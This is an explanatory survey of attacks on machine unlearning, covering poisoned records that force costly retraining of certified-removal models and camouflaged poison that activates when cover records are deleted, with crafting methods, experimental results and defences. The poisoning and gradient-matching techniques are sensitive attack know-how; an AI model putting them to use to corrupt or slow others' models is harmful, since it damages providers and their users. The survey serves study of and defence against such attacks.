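# Attacks on machine unlearning and what they demand of the attacker

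## Machine unlearning and what an attacker has to know, hold and spend

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The provider is the organisation that trains the model and carries out deletions. A deletion request asks the provider to unlearn certain data, called the forget set. Researchers often test unlearning on randomly chosen records, as Cianfarani and Cohen point out in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026), but real requests come from people with their own reasons, and some of those people may be hostile. Since 2021 researchers have shown that an attacker can slow the provider's system, reduce its accuracy or activate hidden behaviour by feeding manipulated records to a model or carefully choosing what to have deleted.

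### Why providers unlearn, and why they avoid retraining

The most familiar reason to unlearn is privacy law, which in several jurisdictions lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. According to Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) in *Machine Unlearning*, deleting the raw records from a database achieves little by itself because the model still holds patterns it learned from them. Providers may also want to remove data for reasons unrelated to privacy, such as outdated records, wrong labels, copyrighted text, or data that someone planted to do harm.

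A provider cannot simply remove a record from a finished model. As Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning*, each update to the parameters builds on all the earlier ones, so a record used early in training affects every later update. Retraining from scratch without the record solves the problem and is practical for a small model, but it is very expensive for a large one. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost 3.5-fold. Using Epoch's data up to July 2026, Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, with a lot of uncertainty. No provider will pay that much to remove one user's data after they close an account. Cheaper methods exist, but Cianfarani and Cohen still consider them unsuited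 to large-scale deployment.

### What counts as unlearning

The usual definition compares the unlearned model with the one that retraining would have produced:

Unlearn(θ, D_f) ≈ A(D \ D_f)

Here θ denotes the trained model's parameters, D the training set, D_f the forget set and A the training algorithm. D \ D_f is the training set without the forget set. Many unlearning methods also use this remaining data, though the formula omits this input for brevity.

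Exact unlearning produces the same probability distribution over models as retraining. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance (the order of the data, for example), and two runs on identical data end in different parameters. Approximate unlearning takes less computation and only aims to come close to that distribution. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives one precise definition of "close": for any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set and the probability that retraining does may differ by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.105 when ε = 0.1.

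The definition does not require the retrained model to be good. If the remaining data are harmful, perfect unlearning produces a harmful model, and several attacks rely on this.

### Three methods that attackers aim at

Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation needed for retraining by structuring the initial training to allow for later deletions. In their exact unlearning method, SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated), the provider splits the training set into separate shards and trains one model on each. The provider adds each shard's data slice by slice, saving the model's parameters before each new slice, and answers queries by combining the models' predictions in a vote. To delete a record, the provider finds its shard, returns to the last parameters saved before the record's slice was added, and resumes training from there without the record.

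With S shards and R slices, the best-case speed-up for a single request is (R + 1)S/2, or 510 for 20 shards and 50 slices. The measured speed-ups were much smaller, because requests that fall in different shards each require a retraining. Compared with full retraining, handling eight requests was 4.63 times faster on a dataset of shopping records, and handling 18 was 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers, with a loss of less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, the speed-up was 1.36 and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points, although starting from an already trained model reduced the loss to about two. Sharding saves time only while there are fewer than about three times as many requests as shards, which is about 60 requests for 20 shards.

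*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) showed a second weakness. SISA's guarantee holds when people fix their deletions in advance, but it can fail when they choose each deletion based on how the model has changed.

Influence-function updates skip retraining and edit the parameters in one step. The provider estimates how far the record pulled the parameters during training, then moves them back by that distance. In the version by Guo and colleagues the new parameters are

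θ′ = θ + H⁻¹g

The vector g is the gradient of the deleted record's contribution to the loss (the model's measured error), and it gives the direction and strength of the record's influence on θ. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss on the remaining records curves around θ. Multiplying g by the inverse of H converts that influence into a change in θ. This step produces exactly the retrained model for least-squares regression, but for logistic regression it leaves a small error, which the provider masks with random noise added during training. In the worst case the error grows in proportion to the number of removals, so a provider that promises to stay within a fixed ε must eventually retrain.

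The proof covers linear models. In deep networks, the full Hessian is too large to store or invert, and *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025) describes the common shortcut of approximating it.

Gradient ascent is the crudest of these methods and probably the easiest to understand. Training moves the parameters in small steps that lower the loss; gradient ascent takes steps that raise it on the forget set:

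θ′ = θ + η∇L(θ; D_f)

where η is the step size and ∇L the gradient. The hope, as *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) puts the rationale, is that this roughly reverses what the model learned from those data. Often it does not. A model that has never seen one particular photograph of a cat will usually still recognise the cat, so driving up its error on that photograph overshoots the target. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, compared 100 unlearned image classifiers with 100 retrained ones and found that most settings either barely changed the model or broke it. The method also has no natural stopping point and is very sensitive to the step size.

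An attacker can exploit the side effects of unlearning. *Confess What You Know* (2026) shows that, to a first approximation, one ascent step on the forget set changes the model's loss on any other data by the step size η times the inner product of the loss gradients for the two sets. If the gradients point the same way, unlearning the forget set also damages the model on the other data. An attacker who can find or construct such a forget set can use it to damage the model on data of their choice.

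### When the attacker acts

Suppose, for example, that an app learns to recognise birds from photographs its users upload. An attack on it has four stages. First, the attacker can upload photographs that she has altered. Then she waits through training, which she doesn't control, and the provider may filter her pictures out or use them months later. Next, she can request deletion. Finally, she can exploit the changed model, perhaps by showing it a bird that it now gets wrong. In some attacks this last stage takes no effort, because the goal was to damage the model.

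*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) divides the same sequence into training, unlearning and post-unlearning phases. It sorts malicious unlearning by whether an attack requires interference in the training phase. In a direct attack, the attacker manipulates nothing before the deletion request. She typically submits a forget set that she has altered, so that an approximate method changes the model more than it should, or in a direction she chooses.

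A preconditioned attack begins with planted data, typically of two kinds. Poison samples are crafted to cause harmful behaviour, and camouflage samples cancel their effect for as long as they stay in the training set. The provider trains on both, along with clean data, and the resulting model appears normal. The attacker then asks the provider to delete the camouflage samples. An honest provider complies, which leaves a model trained on the clean data and the poison. Exact unlearning does not prevent this, because retraining on the remaining records gives the same poisoned result.

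Record matching, in which the provider checks that the requester supplied the data and the model trained on them, can catch some direct attacks but not camouflage attacks. Liu and colleagues observe that the forget set in a direct attack was never in the training data, so it fails the check, whereas camouflage samples pass. But Cianfarani and Cohen study a direct attack in which the requester plants and alters nothing, and picks the genuine records whose loss hurts the model most. Record matching against the training set would let this request through if the requester had the right to delete those records.

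Attacks that only infer what someone deleted threaten privacy rather than the model's behaviour, so they are left out here. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026), for example, recovers deleted labels.

### Six demands

Two attacks with the same success rate can require very different things of the attacker. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attackers on machine learning by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. For unlearning, Jasiorski and colleagues list the number of records to delete, the share of those records that the attacker can choose, and what she knows about the system and the training set. Six demands allow a finer comparison.

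The first requirement is knowledge of the training data, which ranges from the attacker's own records to the complete set. Cianfarani and Cohen contrast participants in a medical study, who do not know each other and can see only their own entries, with a guild of romance novelists, who can pool what they know about the books a model was trained on. Some attackers need only similar data from a public source, which is a much weaker requirement than having the original data.

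Access to the model comes in three levels. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs or losses, like someone who photographs a sparrow and reads the bird app's answer. With grey-box access, she also knows some things about the system, such as an architecture the developer has announced, but not its parameters or the other users' data. White-box access lets her read the parameters and compute gradients, as she could if the developer published the model for download. Liu and colleagues include knowledge of the data and of the unlearning algorithm in these levels. Treating that knowledge separately is more informative, because a person can download a model without knowing what it was trained on.

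Attacks also differ in how many records the attacker must plant. Suppose a restaurant owner posts 20 fake reviews on a site whose model learns from 20,000 genuine ones. If all 20 are poison samples, the poisoning rate (poison samples divided by clean training records) is 0.1 per cent. If he needs another 20 as camouflage, he has to post twice as many reviews, but the poisoning rate stays the same, so the rate alone can understate what an attack requires. If the site's staff label each review as positive or negative, he also needs a clean-label attack, in which the crafted records keep their correct labels.

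The request budget is the number of records an attacker can have unlearned, or the number of unlearning requests she can submit. A supermarket customer can ask the shop to erase the purchases on her own loyalty card. To erase the purchases on a thousand cards, she would have to hold all the cards herself or get a thousand customers to ask. Jasiorski and colleagues note that in a large service hostile requests would mix with ordinary ones, which might strengthen the attack or cancel it, and they leave the question open.

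An attacker may need to know the unlearning method, a requirement that is easy to overlook because in an experiment the researcher chooses both the method and the attack. A musician who asks a streaming service to unlearn her songs from its recommendation model might get only an email saying that the job is done. She can't tell from it whether the service retrained a shard, edited the parameters or ran gradient ascent. An attacker whose forget set exploits gradient ascent may achieve nothing against a provider that retrains. Camouflage depends less on the method, provided that the deletion removes the camouflage samples' effect.

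Finally, the attacker needs computation or queries. A student with one graphics card and a free account limited to 100 queries a day needs 100 days to send 10,000 queries, and the provider may change the model in the meantime. She could instead train or download a surrogate model, a stand-in for the provider's own, and prepare the attack on that. This takes fewer queries but more computing time, and it works only to the extent that the effects on the surrogate carry over to the real model.

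## Poisoned records that make deletion slow (2021–2022)

Providers use influence-function updates because they are fast. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2021) showed that a user can take away much of that speed. The user plants slightly altered records in the training set, waits for the provider to train on them, and then requests their deletion one at a time. These deletions force the provider to retrain far more often than it planned. The model's accuracy hardly changes, but the provider's computing bill rises, much as in a denial-of-service attack on a website. Marchant and colleagues presented the peer-reviewed version at the AAAI conference in 2022.

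The attack targets certified removal, the influence-function scheme of Guo and colleagues for linear models, which retrains the model when the accumulated error gets too large. Guo and colleagues reported that updates were about a thousand times faster than retraining and that, at best, the scheme could make up to 10,000 of them before it had to retrain. Those figures assume that nobody chooses the records maliciously.

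### How the provider keeps count of its own error

Marchant and colleagues use a version of Guo and colleagues' guarantee that adds a second parameter, δ, to the factor e^ε. For every set T of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model is in T) + δ

and the same inequality must hold with the two models swapped. δ is a small extra allowance that lets the ratio fail for very unlikely outcomes. The experiments used ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. If retraining had a 10 per cent chance of producing a model in T, unlearning could have at most about a 27.2 per cent chance. That is a fairly loose promise, and a tighter one would make retraining more frequent.

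The noise that masks the update's errors enters during training, when the provider fits the model by minimising

R(θ; D) + b·θ

where R is the total loss on the training set D plus a penalty, of strength λ, on large parameters (regularisation), and b is a list of random numbers with standard deviation σ. The random term tilts the loss surface a little, so the finished parameters land slightly off the true minimum, in a direction the attacker doesn't know.

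When a deletion request arrives, the provider shifts the parameters by the influence-function step, Δθ = H⁻¹g. In logistic regression, this step slightly misses the new minimum. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the norm of the remaining gradient measures how badly the step missed.

The provider keeps a running upper bound, β, on that length. β starts at zero after training, and each deletion adds to it:

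β ← β + γ · ‖X‖ · ‖Δθ‖ · ‖XΔθ‖

The double bars denote size. X is the table of the remaining records' features, and XΔθ lists how far the edit moves the model's score for each of those records. The constant γ limits how quickly the curvature of the loss can change. Once β passes

β_trigger = σε / √(2 log(3/(2δ)))

the noise may no longer cover the error. The provider must then retrain from scratch, which sets β back to zero. With σ = 10, the default in the experiments, the threshold works out at about 2.28.

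The amount added to β grows roughly with the square of Δθ, so a record whose deletion moves the parameters twice as far adds about four times as much. The guarantee covers privacy but not computing time, so it does not limit how often this can force a retraining.

### Crafting the records

The attacker wants records whose removal changes the model a lot. She starts with ordinary ones, such as scanned handwritten digits, keeps their correct labels, and adjusts the pixels using projected gradient descent. For each image, she works out which pixel changes would slow its deletion most and takes a small step in that direction. Pixel values must stay valid, and the total change must stay small enough to get past an employee who occasionally looks through the data. If a step breaks either limit, she replaces the image with the nearest one that satisfies both. Ten rounds of this process were enough.

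In the main experiments, the changes to a 784-pixel image could total at most 39.2, on a scale where turning one black pixel white counts as 1. The attack was much weaker with a tenth of that limit. It was stronger with no limit, but the digits became unrecognisable. Marchant and colleagues did not test whether people would notice the changes at the 39.2 limit.

The planted images also help train the model whose reaction the attacker is trying to predict, so every pixel she changes alters the model a little. To account for this properly, she would have to retrain a model at each step. Marchant and colleagues instead calculated as if the model had learned only from the clean records, an assumption they call dubious but which weakened the attack only slightly. They also replaced the full formula for β's growth with the size of Δθ alone. Together, the two shortcuts cut the crafting time from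 39.2 seconds to 8.72 on a single graphics card, while the number of requests the provider could handle before retraining rose only from 6.96 to 8.15. A still faster version used only the gradient g and took 3.54 seconds, but it let the provider handle 19.21 requests.

### What the experiments found

Marchant and colleagues trained logistic regression models on four datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, both in ten classes. Binary-MNIST contains only the threes and eights from MNIST. HAR contains sensor signals from people doing six kinds of activity.

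In each run, they replaced a few randomly chosen training records with poisoned ones, trained the model, and requested deletion of the poisoned records one by one. They counted how many requests the provider could handle with fast updates before it first had to retrain, and averaged the count over 100 runs. The accuracies below were measured before any deletions.

| Dataset | Poisoned records | Accuracy without / with attack | Requests before retraining, without attack | Requests before retraining, with attack |
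|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 0.867 / 0.867 | 71.6 | 18.5 |
| Binary-MNIST | 20 | 0.954 / 0.954 | 132 | 8.15 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 0.756 / 0.756 | 119 | 38.9 |
| Human activity | 20 | 0.838 / 0.836 | 42.2 | 8.95 |

The largest fall was on Binary-MNIST, about 94 per cent with no loss of accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST the fall was 67.5 per cent.

The attack used only 20 poisoned images. MNIST has 60,000 training images of ten digits, so about 12,000 are threes and eights, which makes the poisoning rate roughly 0.17 per cent. The drop from 132 to 8.15 is a factor of 16, about what one would expect if deleting a poisoned image moved the parameters four times as far as deleting an ordinary one.

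### The cost of 500 deletions

Suppose a fast update takes 1 unit of computing, a retraining takes 1,000, and the intervals between retrainings on Binary-MNIST stay constant. Without an attack, the provider handles 132 requests with fast updates and retrains on the next, so it retrains once every 133 requests. Over 500 requests, that averages 3.76 retrainings and uses about 4,300 units in total. With poisoned records, the provider retrains once every 9.15 requests, or about 55 times over the same 500 requests, and uses about 55,000 units.

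Retraining for every request would cost a provider 500,000. The attack raises the cost of certified removal about 13-fold, but that is still only a ninth of the cost of always retraining.

The assumption of constant intervals is slightly pessimistic. Marchant and colleagues also ran 500 poisoned deletions in a row, and 7.69 per cent of them forced a retraining, compared with 0.656 per cent for ordinary records. Using the same values for each operation, the totals are about 39,000 units and 3,800 units. Retraining became more frequent as the poisoned images left the training set, probably because 500 poisoned images pull the model away from the clean one the attacker used in her calculations, so her first deletions achieve less than she planned. This many poisoned images also made the attack slightly easier to notice, since accuracy before any deletions fell from 0.955 to 0.947.

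Other settings were worse for the provider. With a tenth of the noise (σ = 1), 53.6 per cent of the poisoned requests forced a retraining, compared with 5.65 per cent of ordinary ones. The provider would then do more than half the computation of retraining every time. But in the long runs, the attack never forced a provider that had been saving computation to retrain on every request.

To reach the total of 55,000 units, the attacker also needs 500 records in the training set, about 4 per cent of the threes and eights. Each poisoned record works only once, so with the 20 records of the main experiment she could force about two retrainings. She would then have to plant more and wait for the provider to train on them.

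The provider can also process requests in batches, since the algorithm retrains at most once per batch. If the provider saved up 50 requests at a time, 500 deletions would cause at most ten retrainings, or about 10,000 units. Privacy law limits how long the provider can wait, because the European and Californian rules require erasure without undue delay. Marchant and colleagues did not test batching, but it looks like an easy and fairly effective defense against their attack.

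### Does the attacker need the training data?

Marchant and colleagues tested the slow-down attack with both white-box and grey-box attackers. The white-box attacker saw everything except the random numbers b, including the other users' data, the architecture and the trained parameters. The grey-box attacker knew only the architecture, so she collected similar records herself, trained a surrogate model on them and crafted the poison against that model. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a different attack, lists the slow-down attack as requiring white-box access to the model, which is true of only some of these experiments.

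An attacker without the real training data did about as well as one who had it. On Binary-MNIST, the provider handled 7.88 deletion requests before retraining when the attacker lacked the data and 8.15 when the attacker had it. On the full MNIST set, it handled 19.0 and 18.5, respectively. These differences are too small to mean much, and the long runs of 500 deletions gave equally close results. The attack therefore doesn't need the training set, at least for these datasets.

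The attacker's substitute data were unusually good because Marchant and colleagues used MNIST's own test images, which come from the same collection as the training images. Someone who attacked one hospital's model with records from another hospital might do noticeably worse, because patients and equipment differ. The surrogate test covered only the two datasets of digits, so it did not measure how well the attack works in such cases.

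The attacker needs to know both the model's architecture and how the provider unlearns. The paper's description of the grey-box attacker mentions only the architecture, but the method for crafting poisoned records assumes that the provider trains and unlearns by certified removal. The details of the update matter less. The version of the attack that takes the least computation ignores them and still cut the retraining interval on Binary-MNIST from 132 to about 19. But the attack works only if the provider's unlearning method has a retraining trigger. Marchant and colleagues report no test in which the attacker guessed the regularisation strength wrongly, although her surrogate model depends on it.

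The attacker mainly needs the provider to accept her records into the training set and let her delete them later. If one account isn't enough, she could use fake accounts to submit more records. She doesn't need to query the model, and the computation takes seconds.

Comparing hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the records submitted for deletion with those of the originals would not block this attack, although Ma and colleagues write that it could. The attacker alters her records before training and then requests the deletion of exactly those records, so the hashes match. Screening new data before training is more promising, but small changes to genuine images are hard to detect. The provider could instead reject every record with an unusually large influence on the model, but it would also lose some legitimate data, perhaps the digits of people with odd handwriting.

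### Which models escape, and what protects the rest

A slow-down attack can work only if deletion time depends on the record. In several simple models, it doesn't. A naive Bayes classifier stores counts of how often each feature occurs in each class. To delete a record, the provider subtracts it from the counts, which takes the same time for a crafted record as for an ordinary one. Linear regression has a similar closed-form update, a fixed calculation that gives the exact answer. This is consistent with the formula for β, since the curvature of squared loss never changes, so γ is zero and β never grows.

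Methods that run for a set number of steps avoid the slowdown for a related reason. If the provider always makes 100 small corrections and then stops, no record can make it do more. Marchant and colleagues suspect, but report no experiment to show, that the attack could then do a different kind of harm, because 100 steps may not be enough to erase a crafted record or may leave the model in an unpredictable state.

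A provider that keeps certified removal can protect itself with more data or stronger regularisation. Deleting one record can move the parameters by at most

‖Δθ‖ ≤ ‖g‖ / (λ(n − 1))

where n is the number of training records. Certified removal also scales each record's features to a length of at most 1. Putting the two together, the most that one deletion can add to β is proportional to ‖g‖²/(λ²(n − 1)). For a gradient of a given size, then, doubling the dataset halves this ceiling, and doubling λ cuts it to a quarter.

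The experiments support this for regularisation. When Marchant and colleagues raised λ from 0.001 to 0.01 on Binary-MNIST, the provider under attack could handle 512 requests before retraining instead of 8.15, but accuracy fell from 0.954 to 0.926 even without an attack. At the higher λ, the poisoned records still cut the number of requests handled before retraining by more than two thirds, from 1,640 to 512, but the attacker had to plant 600 of them. That is about 5 per cent of the threes and eights, although the paper gives the poisoned share as below 1 per cent throughout.

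Extra noise raises the retraining threshold, but it is a poor defence on its own. At λ = 0.0001, ten times the noise lowered accuracy from 0.968 to 0.932, and the provider under attack still handled fewer than one request on average before it had to retrain.

The evidence on dataset size is weaker. Under attack, models trained on the full MNIST set needed retraining after 18.5 deletion requests, against 8.15 for the two-digit subset, which is consistent with the formula. Without an attack, the full set needed retraining sooner, after 71.6 requests against 132. The full set also requires a separate classifier for each of the ten digits, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

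Marchant and colleagues expected the attack to carry over most easily to other certified methods for similar models, because those also edit the parameters and hide the error in noise. They thought a fast deletion method for k-means clustering, which sorts records into groups, was also vulnerable. Poison for it would be harder to craft because the computation needed for a deletion jumps instead of changing smoothly, so the attacker has no gradient to follow.

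In 2021 no certified removal method existed for deep networks, and the approximate methods ran for a fixed number of steps, so there was no retraining trigger to attack. Surveys from 2024 still present the slow-down attack through the linear case. Liu and colleagues tie it to certified removal and its trigger, and *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) calls for further investigation. There seems to be no well-known slow-down attack on a deep network, though work from 2025 or 2026 may have changed that. A provider that adopts certified removal with a similar trigger for a deep network should probably expect someone to try the attack, since each forced retraining would take far more computation than it does for a logistic regression.

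## Poison hidden by other records until they are deleted (2022–2023)

The slow-down attack raises the provider's computing bill but barely changes the model's predictions. Di, Douglas and colleagues cite it as motivation for *Hidden Poison* (2022; presented at NeurIPS 2023), which targets the predictions themselves. Their attack uses poison and camouflage samples to make the model misclassify one chosen input, but only after the attacker has had the camouflage samples deleted.

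### A deer that becomes a bird

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. In one successful run, the attack made the model label a particular photograph of a deer, which was not in the training set, as a bird.

The attacker slightly changes the pixels of some bird photographs and keeps their label, "bird". A model trained on these poison samples and the clean photographs classifies the chosen deer as a bird. The attacker then alters photographs of other deer, keeping the label "deer", to make camouflage samples. A model trained on the clean, poison and camouflage samples together classifies the chosen deer correctly again.

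The provider trains on all of it, and the model correctly labels the chosen deer as a deer. Later the attacker asks the provider to delete the altered deer. The provider retrains on the remaining data, which still includes the altered birds, and the new model labels the chosen deer as a bird. Its accuracy on other photographs hardly changes, so a routine accuracy test would not reveal the error.

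Ordinary poisoning takes effect as soon as the provider deploys the model, and the attacker has little control over when that happens. Camouflage lets her choose when to request the deletion that activates the poison. Di and colleagues give the example of a social media platform whose model filters out unsafe images. An attacker could prepare the model to let through one damaging picture of a politician, then send the deletion request shortly before an election. Other researchers later used camouflage to hide backdoors, which work on any input that carries a trigger.

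### Gradient matching

The attacker wants pixel changes that will make the trained model misclassify the target. Properly testing one set of changes takes a complete training run, and she needs hundreds of tests. Gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues published in 2021, avoids these training runs.

Training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on the training records. Suppose the poison images pull the parameters in the same direction as the chosen deer would if someone had added it to the training set with the label "bird". Then every training step on the poison also makes the model more likely to call that deer a bird, although the deer itself never appears. To get the directions to agree, the attacker minimises

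φ(Δ) = 1 − (g_target · g_poison) / (‖g_target‖ ‖g_poison‖)

Δ is the list of pixel changes. g_target is the gradient of the loss on the chosen deer when it is labeled "bird", and g_poison is the sum of the gradients on the altered birds, which are also labeled "bird". The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so φ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

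Ideally the gradients would agree at every stage of training. That is again too much to compute, so the attacker matches them only at θ_clean, the parameters of a model she trains on the clean data.

For the camouflage she minimises the same kind of expression:

ψ(Δ) = 1 − (h_target · h_camouflage) / (‖h_target‖ ‖h_camouflage‖)

Here h_target is the gradient on the chosen deer with its true label, "deer", and h_camouflage is the sum of the gradients on the altered deer. She computes both at θ_poisoned, the parameters of a model trained on the clean data plus the poison. She therefore has to finish the poison and train that model before she can start the camouflage.

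For either set, she begins with random changes and improves them over 250 steps. After each step she cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. She can restart from new random changes several times and keep the version with the lowest φ or ψ.

The attacker can leave the labels correct because a gradient also depends on the pixels, and changing the pixels alone gives enough control over it. In most experiments, the attacker could change each colour value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, about 6 per cent of the range. A person checking the data would see an ordinary bird labelled "bird".

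Di and colleagues also tried a simpler camouflage, a second copy of each poison image with the opposite label. If the two classes are y = 1 and y = −1 and the model is trained with the linear loss −y·f(x), where f(x) is its score, the two losses add up to −y·f(x) + y·f(x) = 0, so the copies cancel the poison exactly. On a linear classifier with a slightly different loss, 100 poison images worked in every run at the limit of 16. The copies hid them in 40 per cent of runs, compared with 70 per cent for 200 clean-label camouflage images. Copies with flipped labels are also easy to detect, since the provider can remove any image that appears with both labels.

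### How often it worked

For neural networks, the main CIFAR-10 experiment used 300 poison samples and 300 camouflage samples, each 0.6 per cent of the training set. Di and colleagues altered existing training images instead of adding new ones, a choice they don't expect to matter. They ran five trials per architecture, each with a different target, and had the provider unlearn by retraining from scratch.

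They report how often the target was misclassified without the camouflage and, among those trials, how often the camouflage had kept the prediction correct. The complete attack needs both, so the last column is the product of the two rates.

| Architecture | Misclassified after deletion | Of those, correct before deletion | Complete attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| VGG-16 | 80% | 75% | 60% |
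| ResNet-18 | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| ResNet-34 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| MobileNetV2 | 60% | 33% | 20% |

Camouflage success on ResNet-34 is 70 per cent or more according to the paper's text, but 50 per cent in its table of results. VGG-11's general accuracy was 85.01 per cent on clean data, 85.10 per cent with both sets planted and 85.03 per cent after the deletion.

The camouflage is clearly less reliable than the poison. On ResNet-50, the poison worked in four of five trials, but the camouflage hid it in only one of those four. When the camouflage fails, the model misclassifies the target from the start, so the attacker still does the harm but cannot choose when it begins.

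The attacker also needs roughly as much camouflage as poison. On ResNet-18, with 500 images in each set, the camouflage worked in 80 per cent of the trials where the poison did. When Di and colleagues doubled the poison and left the camouflage at 500, that rate fell to 20 per cent. Extra targets also make the attack harder. When ten targets shared 500 poison and 500 camouflage images, poisoning succeeded for 21 per cent and camouflage for 15 per cent.

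All of these rates are rough. In a second experiment with the same settings (ResNet-18, 500 and 500 images, a limit of 16), camouflage success was 20 per cent instead of 80. The trials behind the 80 per cent figure used eight restarts and the second experiment may have used fewer, but with only five trials each, chance could explain much of the difference. In the second experiment, flipping and rotating the training images at random, as many developers do, cut poisoning success from 100 to 60 per cent and raised camouflage success from 20 to 100. The attack still worked when 30 per cent of both sets were lost at random, which could happen if a provider collects only part of what the attacker posted. With 40 per cent lost, the poison worked in one trial out of five.

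The attack was harder on larger photographs. Di and colleagues tested it on Imagenette and Imagewoof, ten-class subsets of ImageNet with 9,469 and 9,025 training images. All of Imagewoof's classes are kinds of dog. They planted about 600 poison and 600 camouflage samples in each, together about 13 per cent of the training set. On Imagenette, the poison worked in 25 per cent of trials with VGG-16, and the camouflage hid it in all of those. With ResNet-18, the poison worked in 40 per cent of trials and the camouflage hid it in half of those. On Imagewoof, with ResNet-18, the poison worked in 50 per cent of trials and the camouflage hid it in 75 per cent of those. These numbers need some caution, because the paper gives five trials per setting, which can't produce a rate of 25 or 50 per cent. Accuracy also shifted by up to 7 per cent, which a provider might well notice.

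### Computing cost, and the trouble with trying again

Training one CIFAR-10 network took about 45 minutes, and crafting each set of images took about an hour and a half. The attacker trains a clean model, crafts the poison, trains a poisoned model and crafts the camouflage, which takes about four and a half hours in total. Testing the attack by training on the full mixture adds another 45 minutes. Di and colleagues had not optimised their code, so an attacker could probably go faster.

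They argue that low success rates are not an obstacle, because the attacker can test attempts privately and deploy only one that worked. If each attempt succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. In the experiments, though, every trial used a different target as well as different random choices. An attacker who cares about one picture of one politician can't swap it for an easier one. If some pictures are hard to poison, ten attempts on the same picture will tend to fail together.

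There is evidence that many pictures are hard to attack. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) used gradient matching against 100 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 targets, and it failed on 71.2 per cent of them. The success rates in the table above are much higher, at 60 to 100 per cent, but they come from only five targets.

### Is it a white-box attack?

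Di and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture, has a target, and can compute gradients on a trained model. They note that an attacker with the training data could train a model herself and compute the gradients on that. They describe the attack as "not black-box" because it uses gradients, and they leave a black-box version as an open question.

The label "white-box" doesn't fit the attack well either. The provider has not yet trained the target model when the attacker crafts her images, so she has no parameters to read and works on her own models throughout. Di and colleagues use the term "white-box" for a supplementary test with a different poisoning technique, in which the poison worked in 90 per cent of trials and the camouflage in 67 to 78 per cent of those. Pawelczyk and colleagues say that targeted poisoning in general requires the attacker to know the specific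 training data, the training algorithm and the architecture, but they do not list the provider's parameters.

So the label overstates what the attacker needs from the model and includes too little about the data she needs. In all the main experiments, the attacker had the provider's own clean training set. Marchant and colleagues also tested their slow-down attack with substitute data. Di and colleagues report no such test for their attack, which may depend more on the real data because it has to control a single prediction precisely.

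The architecture matters less. Di and colleagues crafted images on one architecture, trained another on them, and found that the attack could transfer. They ran three trials for each pair of architectures, which is enough to show that transfer happens but too few to estimate how often.

The other demands are more modest. The attacker makes no queries to the provider's model, but she needs the provider to delete a few hundred records that she herself supplied. It remains an open question how many records a person could plant in a working service. Filtering out unusual data would not help much, because the altered images lie about as far from their class average as clean ones do. Di and colleagues mention that other researchers found defences against gradient-matching poison in 2022, and these might work here too.

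### Why exact retraining completes the attack

Retraining without the camouflage gives the attacker the model she wants, one trained on clean data plus poison. A provider that retrains from scratch therefore comes closer to producing that model than one that saves compute by approximating retraining.

Retraining would cure the model if the provider knew which records were poison and removed them all, but identifying only some of them is often not enough. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, manipulated 1 per cent of a training set and found that retraining still left the harm in place when the provider had identified 80 per cent of the manipulated records. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, make the same point about hidden triggers, which the unidentified poison puts back into the retrained model. In the camouflage attack, the provider has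 identified none of the poison, and the deletion request names only the records that were suppressing its effect.

If the same account supplied both the poison and the camouflage, however, the provider could remove both by deleting all of that account's data whenever its holder requests a partial deletion. An attacker could avoid this by submitting the poison and the camouflage from separate accounts.

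### The camouflage must really go

These attacks depend on the provider actually removing the camouflage's influence, which many practical unlearning methods may not do. Pawelczyk and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Hidden Poison*, trained models on poisoned data and then tried to remove all of the poison with unlearning methods.

They tested eight methods, allowing each at most 10 per cent of the computing used for the original training. Some methods keep training on the remaining data, with or without added noise. Others retrain only the last few layers, use gradient ascent, or weaken the parameters that matter most to the forget set. They used a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 images, and GPT-2, a small language model with 355 million parameters, with 25,000 film reviews. Poison made up 1.5 to 2.5 per cent of the images.

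No method matched full retraining across the different kinds of poison, but some did quite well against poison meant to lower accuracy in general. With 1,250 poisoned images, accuracy was 69.6 per cent before unlearning and 89.2 per cent after full retraining. Continued training on the clean remainder raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent. Retraining only the last three layers lowered it to 43.3 per cent, and gradient ascent lowered it to 10 per cent, the level of random guessing.

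Gradient-matching poison aimed at single images was harder to remove. Continued training and the last-layer methods removed little or none of it. Gradient ascent removed some of it from the image classifier, but general accuracy fell by well over ten percentage points.

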